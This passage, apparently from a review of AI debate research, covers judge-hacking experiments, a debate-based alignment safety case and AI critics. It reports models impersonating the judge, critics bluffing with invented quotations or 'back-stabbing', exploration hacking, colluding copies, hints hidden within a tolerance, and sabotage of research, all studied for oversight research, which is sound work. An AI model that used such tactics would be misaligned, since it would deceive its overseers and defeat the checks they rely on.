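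Consultancy with assigned answers is still useful to a developer worried about a model that deliberately misleads its supervisors, because it tests how a judge copes with a skilled liar. A consultant who is usually right provides little evidence about that. But the judge alone and a consultant who chooses its own answer are better comparisons for deciding whether to use debate to label answers.

### Why the results differ

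Hidden information explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Debate didn't help Parrish and colleagues' judges, who also lacked time to read the story, and GPT-4's debates did no better than its consultancies when the story was hidden. The debaters' skill probably explains part of the GPT-4 result. GPT-4 repeated itself, while Khan and colleagues used a newer model and kept only its most persuasive arguments.

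When the judge has the same information as the debaters, a judge as capable as they are has little to gain from debate, while one that is much too weak can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Kenton and colleagues' results fit this, since the weakest and strongest judges both did worse in debates than alone. Elasky and colleagues give a more exact explanation, which developers could check before using debate by finding out whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks what the critic says.

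Carro and colleagues suggest that their results also fit the idea that debate helps when the gap between judge and debater is in a middle range, with Claude Sonnet 4 too close to the debater and the small models too far below it. But people gained from debate even though they presumably had the largest gap. The explanation works only if people are better at weighing an unfamiliar argument than small models that know more facts, which is plausible but untested in the study. Human judges also had no consistent advantage over AI judges. They did better than AI models on Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, but worse than GPT-4o given a persona on the COVID-19 claims.

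The experiments agree more closely about the number of rounds, and their results fit poorly with the theory. Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions didn't help, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing. In the theorems, a weak judge can settle a hard question only because extra turns narrow the dispute. The debates in these experiments hardly tested this narrowing, because they were mostly a few hundred words long and ended with the judge weighing each side's case as a whole.

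*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)* keeps debate's method of narrowing a disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can verify, but has the advisers cooperate instead of compete. This raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average. The approach seems most useful when judges are much weaker than the advisers, which is also when judges gain least from ordinary debate. But without competition, a model trained for this role would need some other reason not to agree with its partner on a lie.

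## What happens when models are trained to win debates

In most experiments so far, researchers told models to argue and then measured how well the judge did. Irving and colleagues had proposed the more demanding step of training the debaters on the judge's verdicts until honest answers became the way to win. But this training also rewards anything else that sways the judge.

### How judge hacking differs from a mistake

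Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gives an example of a judge's mistake on a school mathematics problem. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. A small language model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model nearly five times as large, accepted the answer.

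A mistake like this becomes judge hacking when the reward for it makes similar answers more common. Wang trained a model with half a billion parameters on the approval of one judge at a time, without an opposing debater. After 150 training steps, the results on new problems were:

| Size of judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
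| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judges stayed the same during training, but the model's answers changed, and a growing share of the wrong ones were of a kind that the judge accepted. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, it finished at 32%. The training was therefore too short to teach it much arithmetic, but the fall to 9% came from rewarding the model for the judge's approval.

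A judge's error rate before training may be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards. Having the judge vote several times won't help much if the same kind of answer misleads it every time. In a debate, the model that answers can also exploit the judge's weaknesses to get wrong answers accepted, and its critic can exploit them to get right answers rejected.

### Early training experiments

One of the first attempts to train debaters was Anthropic's work in 2023 on two-player debates over two-choice questions. Training the debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, according to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023).

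Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported the first clear gain a year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a Llama model to debate about stories the judge could not see, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training lone consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge in an earlier study had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time, so this time the team trained a better-calibrated judge.

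Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, half of which were false. Their experiment could therefore test whether trained debaters make a judge more accurate, but not whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

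One model played both roles, solving a problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. Both could reason privately before writing. The judge voted on whether Alice's final answer was correct, and the two roles split the reward in proportion to the votes. The judge never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results and to train one model for comparison.

| What the training rewarded | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
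|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge's approval after a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Matching the true answer | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers gives a rough ceiling. The lack of an answer key cost 4.67 points without a critic, and debate won back 2.11 of them:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The percentage is sensitive because the gap is small. If debate had peaked one point lower, it would have recovered only 24% of the gap. The ceiling also comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really was higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

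### Why staying near the peak matters more

The researchers needed the answer key to find these peaks. On a task without one, a developer sees only the reward, and in training without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The developer would have no reason to stop at 72.6% and would probably train well past it. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps, so stopping at the wrong moment would have reduced accuracy much less.

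The judge's verdicts show the same difference. Kenton and colleagues measured them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict matches the truth and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to it. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

When trained without a critic, Alice learned to insert passages in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. About 90% of her answers contained such passages 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Alice did not develop these habits in debate training, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

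Kenton and colleagues also tested two simpler remedies that didn't use a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then deteriorated quickly.

Debate training also took longer to reach its peak. The researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

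### What the critic learned

Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. He won almost every debate in preliminary runs until the researchers limited the length of his critiques. Even with a 150-word limit, he began using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated debates.

The reward explains why. If three-quarters of Alice's answers are right, a critic who objects only to the wrong ones can expect to win about a quarter of the debates. To win more, he has to persuade the judge to reject right answers, which a perfect judge would never do. If the judge has weaknesses, he can learn to exploit them.

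Bob's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions. He often followed them early in training, but by the end he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Instructions to give only the strongest evidence against Alice led to the same behaviour.

Training also overrode instructions to lie. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she did so at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, with or without a critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to mislead people might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

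They then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Bob now mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply had not helped with the normal judge, but it did with this one. She answered with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and her accuracy on new problems came close to what debate achieved with the normal judge.

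Another experiment suggests that persuading the judge of the truth is part of the difficulty. Bob learned to classify Alice's answers reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for classifying them correctly, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or that it changed its verdict too rarely.

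Kenton and colleagues conclude that training current models to debate leads to judge hacking by default, unless developers restrict the debaters, as the word limit did.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less reassuring result, reported in the research update *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One debater proposed a solution to a competition maths problem and the other criticised it. In the longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic spoke again.

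With the weaker judge, debate training improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic, but less than training on true answers. After about 50 steps of the longer version, however, the judge began rejecting a growing number of correct solutions. The critic had learned to harshly criticize every solution, calling it incomplete or "not sufficient as a proof". It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first statement and then attack the solution in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab".

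The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected many correct solutions, because the training method compared each solution with seven other attempts at the same problem and favored those that scored above average. If the judge accepted 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution would still receive four times as much reward on average. The method stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts correct solutions no more often than wrong ones.

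Wells and colleagues suggest that if developers want only the proposer's answers, a dishonest critic and a decline in the judge's accuracy may be acceptable. They still regard the hacking as perhaps their most important observation. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time, but they don't know whether these fixes would last or just lead to subtler tricks. Their evidence is also limited because they used one random seed and spent more effort refining the instructions for debate than for the comparison.

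### Whether the critic needs training

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training without the expense of retraining a model. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, more than 52,000 pieces of text per question. A weaker model judged the results. The researchers could then work out what would happen if the proposer always used the most successful of, say, ten solutions and the critic used the most damaging of ten critiques.

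On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. On these problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, a critic that was only instructed to find fault did nearly as well as one whose best attacks were chosen. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs.

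Better critiques did help on some questions, though the averages don't show it, usually because the critic found a case where the program gave the wrong result. In one example, the program had to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on three points in a row, starting from the middle, where the program's formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5 (one step to reach an end, then four on average to reach the other), so the judge was right to reject the program but did so because of an incorrect calculation.

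The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from optimising the critic. Gould and colleagues also say that a benefit may appear only under stronger pressure, once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary critic.

### Why the three studies disagree

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
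| Tasks | Maths with room to improve | Maths the model had nearly mastered | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, answering in one word |
| Critic's limit | 50–150 words | 768 tokens, perhaps 500 words | One to three paragraphs |
| Pressure to win | Full training, several runs | Training, one random seed | Picking the best of several samples |
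| Effect on the judge | Verdicts stayed reliable for longer | More correct answers rejected | A critic reduced hacking where it occurred |

Kenton and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with Wells and colleagues to the tasks. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems it was given, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. A model that has little mathematics left to learn may have more to gain from improving its rhetoric.

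Critique length is probably at least as important, since critics dominated Kenton and colleagues' experiment until a limit was set. Wells and colleagues partly blame the critic speaking last, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment. A weak judge can't be the whole explanation either, because the same hacking appeared, though more slowly, when the Qwen model judged copies of itself. No study has varied these conditions one at a time.

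The disagreement about the critic is more direct. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, whereas Gould and colleagues found that an untrained critic provided most of the benefit. Gould and colleagues' method picks among answers to one question, so unlike real training, it can't find a trick that works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that success with the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, presumably because the judge's weaknesses are similar across problems. A fixed critic might therefore be enough at first but fail later.

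None of these experiments used the rules that theorists designed to narrow a dispute step by step. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on one such set of rules, prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Mistakes that many judges share

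Debaters could also exploit human weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that even trained judges are prone to hindsight bias and statistical errors. It tests whether deliberately chosen rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage, particularly in debates with known correct answers, and concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

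Even rare mistakes could be serious if debaters can predict them. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and an argument breaks down into 1,000 of them. The judge would be wrong about roughly ten. If the debate ended at a random claim, the verdict would be wrong only 1% of the time. But debaters influence where it ends, so a dishonest debater who can predict the judge's mistakes could win by steering the debate to any one of those ten claims.

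*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026), a theoretical paper described by Carro and colleagues, shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win when a debate keeps breaking claims into smaller ones. Good average accuracy offers little protection, because the result depends on the claims within a debater's reach that the judge assesses worst. The protocol in the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* can tolerate a small share of errors in unknown places. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure that share when many of the questions have no known answers.

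Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that juries of varied judges could help. If seven judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time. If a question misleads most people, so that each judge has a 40% chance of getting it right, a majority of seven independent judges is right only 29% of the time. A jury therefore needs members who are misled by different things, and adding people who are misled by the same things can make the verdict worse.

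AI judges seem to make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member panel drawn from five leading small models. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests a similar result for a larger panel. Carro and colleagues hoped that mixing people and AI models would add variety, but people who discussed with varied AI judges did not improve in accuracy significantly more than people who discussed only with each other. The debaters argued for assigned statements and had not been trained against these judges, so the experiment didn't test whether a jury can withstand debaters who have learned its weaknesses.

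### What mathematics cannot show

Kenton and colleagues found that debate kept the judge reliable, while Wells and colleagues found that it did not. Both could tell because they had an answer key. Without one, on a question such as which experiment a laboratory should run next, a developer might not be able to tell the two outcomes apart. Mixing in some questions with known answers would give the developer warning of an unreliable judge, but only if the debaters used the same tricks on both kinds of question.

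Kenton and colleagues want to extend debate to "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic check. They expect judges to find it harder there to tell sound reasoning from flattery or from an argument that only sounds plausible. Their mathematics task, though, may have been harder than necessary in one respect. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed solution can still end with the right number, so even after Bob found a real error, the judge might still have had to solve the problem. If the judge had been asked to assess the reasoning instead, finding the error could have been enough.

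In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) list five limits on human supervision: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. Competition mathematics mainly tests lack of expertise. If two people disagree about whether an AI adviser should put a patient's wishes above the patient's safety, more expertise may not settle the disagreement, and there may be no correct verdict for checking whether a debater has hacked the judge.

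## The argument from winning debates to a safe system

A developer who trains a model by debate and sees its answers improve, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, still needs a reason to believe that the model is safe to use. One way to provide this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is supported by something like a test result or a proof. The writer also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and explains why each is not a concern.

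Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined such an argument at the UK's AI Security Institute in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet, and they left some evidence boxes in their diagrams blank. Earlier safety case sketches for AI relied mainly on test results, whereas this one assumes the model could do serious harm and uses the way developers trained it to argue that it won't.

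The imagined model is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside an AI company. One copy discusses ideas with staff but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Staff send this second copy a question, and it spends about 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back a research paper. Staff then reset the datacentre. They don't ask it to make value judgements, which avoids questions that may have no correct verdict.

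The argument needs five things to be true:

1. The debate game rewards honesty, which here means giving correct answers.
2. The human judgements behind the verdicts are good enough.
3. Training explores enough to find the honest strategy.
4. The model stays honest in use, with the help of continued training.
5. The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

### What the game rewards

Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure, because nobody can check the model's answers against the truth. In this procedure, a simulated human judge rules on every line of a dispute that contains every possible argument and counterargument. The first premise holds if debate gives nearly the same results as the procedure and the procedure is usually right.

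The support for the first half is mathematical. The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving had not yet published. A corrected proof now exists, but it covers only arguments that a few small errors can't overturn. On questions without such arguments, Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer, which is safe but unhelpful. They had no evidence about how many questions in AI research have such arguments. Researchers could find out by altering small parts of the evidence in finished projects and measuring how much the conclusions change.

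The second half could fail if a debater uses a word with different meanings in different parts of an argument, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in OpenAI's physics debates. A judge who sees only one part won't notice the switch. Cross-examination can expose it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, and the sketch lists combining the two as an open problem.

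Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when a game always rewards the correct answer, many arguments may win equally well. A debater can then choose among them to serve some other aim, by deciding which true facts to mention, how to frame them and in what order to present them.

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice predicts how people would answer each question and loses only if a disputed prediction is off by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the honest prediction is 75% and the judge would accept anything between 74.9% and 75.1%. Alice can predict slightly high to hint at one thing or slightly low to hint at another, and still win. Each hint reveals very little, but the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for a bias that persists over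 many rounds. This gives the judge more work and limits only the tactic they studied.

The research agent could similarly write a paper in which every statement is true but the selection of statements is misleading. Buhl and colleagues accept that a debate about whether the paper contains untrue claims might miss this. Debating the agent's individual actions as it works would help somewhat.

### The people behind the verdicts

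Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. Random mistakes by judges should cancel out over a long training run, but consistent ones won't, because the model can learn to produce whatever judges wrongly approve.

People can't judge every debate, so a second model has to simulate human judges, and its verdicts must match theirs. That model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the model being trained. The proposed defence is to use a simulator that tests show is too weak to plan such a deception, on the grounds that simulating human judges doesn't require superhuman ability.

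Trial debates in mathematics and other subjects with known answers can show how often judges are wrong. But judges may do worse in subjects without known answers, and nobody knows what error rate would be low enough for a system to be safe.

The judge's error rate may have to be very low. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn only from the judge's verdicts and never see the correct answers. It constructs problems that a learner can master after d mistakes if the judge is always right. But if the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to d × k for every learner. If d is 10, for example, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to on the order of 500 mistakes. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually settle near the share of wrong labels.

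These worst cases show that a low average error rate is not enough by itself. They don't refute the claim that random errors cancel out, because the wrong verdicts in them fall where they do the most damage.

In research, the small questions at the end of a debate may also need expert judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of another, which experts may disagree about. Debate still helps if each small question is easier to judge than the original one, but it isn't known how often this is true in AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it on questions that experts can settle and non-experts can't, by measuring how much each method of oversight improves the non-experts' answers.

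### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A developer can see when the reward stops rising. That may mean the debaters are playing as well as they can, or only that they have stopped finding improvements. Lechner and colleagues complain that earlier theory mostly skipped this problem, because proving that a winning strategy exists doesn't show that a model can learn it. They found cases where opposed debaters can never learn the task but cooperating debaters can learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. But cooperating debaters in their model both want to find the truth, and debate was meant to work without assuming that.

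Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, Bob might never use an objection that he doesn't want people to know about. They admit that their reason for ranking this danger first is "mostly a hunch". They have no reliable way to rule it out, and call this a major gap.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If she was winning 80% of debates and still wins 79%, her strategy probably has no large weakness, and there is less reason to suspect that she was holding back. If she falls to 50%, the debaters had not reached their best play when the reward levelled off. Another test is to take the best of many attempts by a trusted model as a rough minimum for the improvement that training should have produced. Researchers could check these tests by training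 some models to hold back and seeing whether the tests expose them.

### Debaters with a shared aim or a shared blind spot

The test with a frozen Alice works only if Bob tries to win. The two debaters are often copies of one model, so if that model has an aim of its own, both copies have it. Suppose the aim is to get people to trust a faulty monitoring tool. Alice says the tool works, and Bob, who knows about the fault, raises a weaker objection and loses.

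The rules discourage this collusion because Bob would gain by pointing out the fault. If he did so even once, training would reward him and make him more likely to do it again. The collusion lasts only while neither copy tries the winning objection, so good evidence that training explores such objections would also be evidence against collusion.

A shared blind spot is harder to detect. If neither copy can find the fault, Bob isn't passing up any reward, so a test of exploration won't reveal the problem. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' errors to overlap more than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training methods. Using a different model as Bob might help, but models trained against the same reward model would still inherit its biases, and the two sides might no longer be equally capable.

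### Honesty after training

A model might behave honestly while developers are training it and differently once it is in use. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose that the company never stop training it. Every answer and every action in the datacentre would be debated, and the company would retrain the model on the verdicts at short intervals, so the model would face the same pressure to be correct as before. The company would need evidence that retraining happens often enough, that it reaches every copy, and that the model can't switch it off.

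As an extra check on the finished research paper, the company trains a version of the model as a checker, holds several debates about the paper, and uses the paper only if it passes all of them. If each debate missed a false paper 10% of the time, and the misses were independent, only 1 false paper in 1,000 would get through three debates. But if the same flaw fooled the checker every time, three debates would catch no more false papers than one.

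Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) ran an early test of this kind of check in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. They asked AI judges to spot sabotaged AI research and found that debate had little or no benefit over a judge working alone.

Continued training could also preserve the wrong motive. A model that had learned only to please its grader could win debates without any commitment to honesty. Buhl and colleagues' plan might survive that, because the grading never stops. As long as the judge rewards correct answers, a model seeking the judge's approval will try to give them. But the argument would then depend more on the second premise, since the model would knowingly give a wrong answer wherever it expected the judge to prefer one. If the company ever stopped the training, the argument would offer no reason to expect honesty.

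### What a 1% error rate costs

The last premise is that the setting is low-stakes, meaning that a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. The sketch uses Christiano's definition. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do and k the number of decisions the model makes before the next retraining. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose a company's research assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 1% wrong. If each right answer saves a day of work and each wrong one wastes two days, the company saves 990 days and loses 20. Staff can correct mistakes as they find them, and retraining can make similar ones less common.

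Now suppose a system with the same error rate makes 1,000 decisions, and any wrong one causes an irreversible disaster. Retraining after the first error would be too late. If the errors are independent, a disaster is more likely than not after 69 decisions and almost certain by the end. The error rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for a 99% chance of getting through all 1,000 safely.

Buhl and colleagues can't tell where the judge will fail, so they assume that every error the research assistant makes does as much harm as possible. They argue that the assistant would need to take several bad actions in one run to produce a false paper that passes the checks. Suppose it needs 20, and a run has 500 actions. With a 1% error rate, the average run has five bad actions, and if errors are independent, the chance of 20 or more is less than one in a million.

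However, a model that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also has a 1% error rate. The plan relies on debate to penalise the bad actions during that run, and on the resets to stop the model from building on them in the next one. Buhl and colleagues list several ways this could fail. The model might interfere with the resets, or separate copies might follow the same plan without communicating, because they are the same system. Continued training might also make the model more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to carry out sabotage. Teams trying to sabotage papers could estimate how many bad actions it takes.

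The sketch covers only the danger of false papers. Malicious code hidden in the agent's output, an escape from the datacentre, and manipulation of staff by the copy that talks to them each need a separate argument. For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest having the model generate many possible actions and checking them before it takes one, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

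### When the research is about safety

Buhl and colleagues hoped that companies could use such an agent for alignment research, the work of making later and more dangerous systems safe. A year later, in the paper with Bowkis, three of them questioned whether this work is low-stakes. A company might use the agent's research to decide whether to release its next model. One wrong paper may do little harm, but a wrong conclusion drawn from all the papers together could lead the company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices the mistake.

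Suppose ten papers each give evidence that the next model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, the probability is 20%. A company that treated the papers as independent could therefore be far too confident, even if every paper were correct about its own results.

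Bowkis and colleagues think debate doesn't yet deal with this well. Debate usually breaks a claim into parts that logically imply it, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, and the result depends on how their errors are related. Prover-estimator debate does require Bob to say how the parts depend on one another, but these relationships can be very hard to work out. A group of papers may share a weakness even when no two of them seem related. The relationships can also change suddenly. If the next model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

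One suggestion is for an agent to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Developers could score these studies by whether a second agent can predict the original research's conclusions from them alone. Another suggestion is to test whether agents correctly combine the probabilities of related events.

The same problem affects the safety case itself. Buhl and colleagues hoped to strengthen it by adding independent arguments, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings, so that a flaw in any one argument would matter less. How much this helps depends on how independent the arguments are.

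### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving has since left the AI Security Institute and co-founded Resolution, which works on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In August 2026, at the ILIAD III conference, he spent 90 minutes debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for arguing that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. According to gustaf (2026), *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by stating his belief that aligning superintelligence is beyond the reach of "current human institutions or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

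Yudkowsky and Irving are closer in their opinion of present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that if superintelligence is built with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Irving told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent system, even in a simplified model. Irving also said there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. Current models become less accurate after a couple of turns of argument, so experiments with them don't resemble the debates that would matter most.

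*The Problem* also gives a reason to doubt that the conditions in the safety case would last. In Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. If AI research went the same way, a company's model might be only slightly superhuman, as the safety case assumes, for a short time. Irving also expects the time to be short. He thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years and that AI companies should already have slowed down.

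Irving argues for continuing because theory lets researchers study superintelligent systems before anyone builds them. Computers can check proofs, so AI can speed up theoretical work more safely than work that depends on human judgement. Resolution is pursuing six lines of research, including scalable oversight, and doesn't need all of them to succeed. Even a proof that a method fails could persuade companies to change course.

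A proof that a method works would not fully answer Yudkowsky, whose claim was about institutions. A company would still have to choose that method, pay for it and apply it correctly. Irving agrees in part, accepting that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and that competing companies would find them hard to adopt. Irving thinks even a little government pressure to coordinate could make the difference.

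## Other ways of helping people oversee AI

In debate, a second AI system is rewarded for finding fault with the first. Researchers have proposed several other ways to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone, and most don't use an opposing system.

Suppose an AI system has written a 100-page report recommending that a town build a flood barrier. The report counts avoided damage to the harbour twice, on page 41 as a saving for local businesses and on page 63 as a saving for the town. If that damage is counted only once, the barrier costs more than it saves. A council officer has one afternoon to approve or reject the report. In a debate, the opposing AI system would gain by pointing out the two pages, and the officer would need to read only those.

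### Criticism from an AI system

The closest alternative to debate is a single AI critic, which lists the report's faults with page numbers for the officer to check. This may often be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's first statement provided nearly all of debate's benefit. But no opponent answers the critic, so the officer has to recognise invented faults without help.

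*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested AI criticism at OpenAI on summaries of short texts. Raters who saw up to eight AI-written criticisms found about 50% more flaws. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw, raters found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. About 71% of the raters' criticisms were valid with help and 73% without, so the extra ones were not just false alarms. But the models were better at classifying a summary as flawed than at describing the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critic like this might classify the flood report as unsound without directing the officer to pages 41 and 63.

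In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. For most of the training data, contractors hid bugs in ChatGPT's answers and then ranked critiques by how well they exposed those bugs. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. They didn't train a new model on the assisted ratings, so they could only assume that better bug-finding would lead to better models.

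A study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, comes much closer to the flood report. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The papers had a median length of 8,500 words, and most came with supplementary files and code.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
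|---|---|---|
| Top-rated person for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated person for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms, which may have helped the AI reviewers in the last column, because people's longer lists had room for minor points. If errors are independent, a list of five at these rates has a 52% to 63% chance of containing at least one wrong criticism. The AI reviewers also lost track of content across long papers and supplementary files, which a reviewer would need to follow to catch the double counting on pages 41 and 63. Adding AI critics would help less than adding people, since pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of cases and pairs of human reviewers in 3%. Stronger models have come out since.

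The AI conference AAAI-26 has already used AI critics on a large scale, running AI reviews on all 22,977 submissions to its main track, according to Kim and colleagues. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers, who preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents also complained that the AI misread some equations and tables and was poor at judging which problems mattered most.

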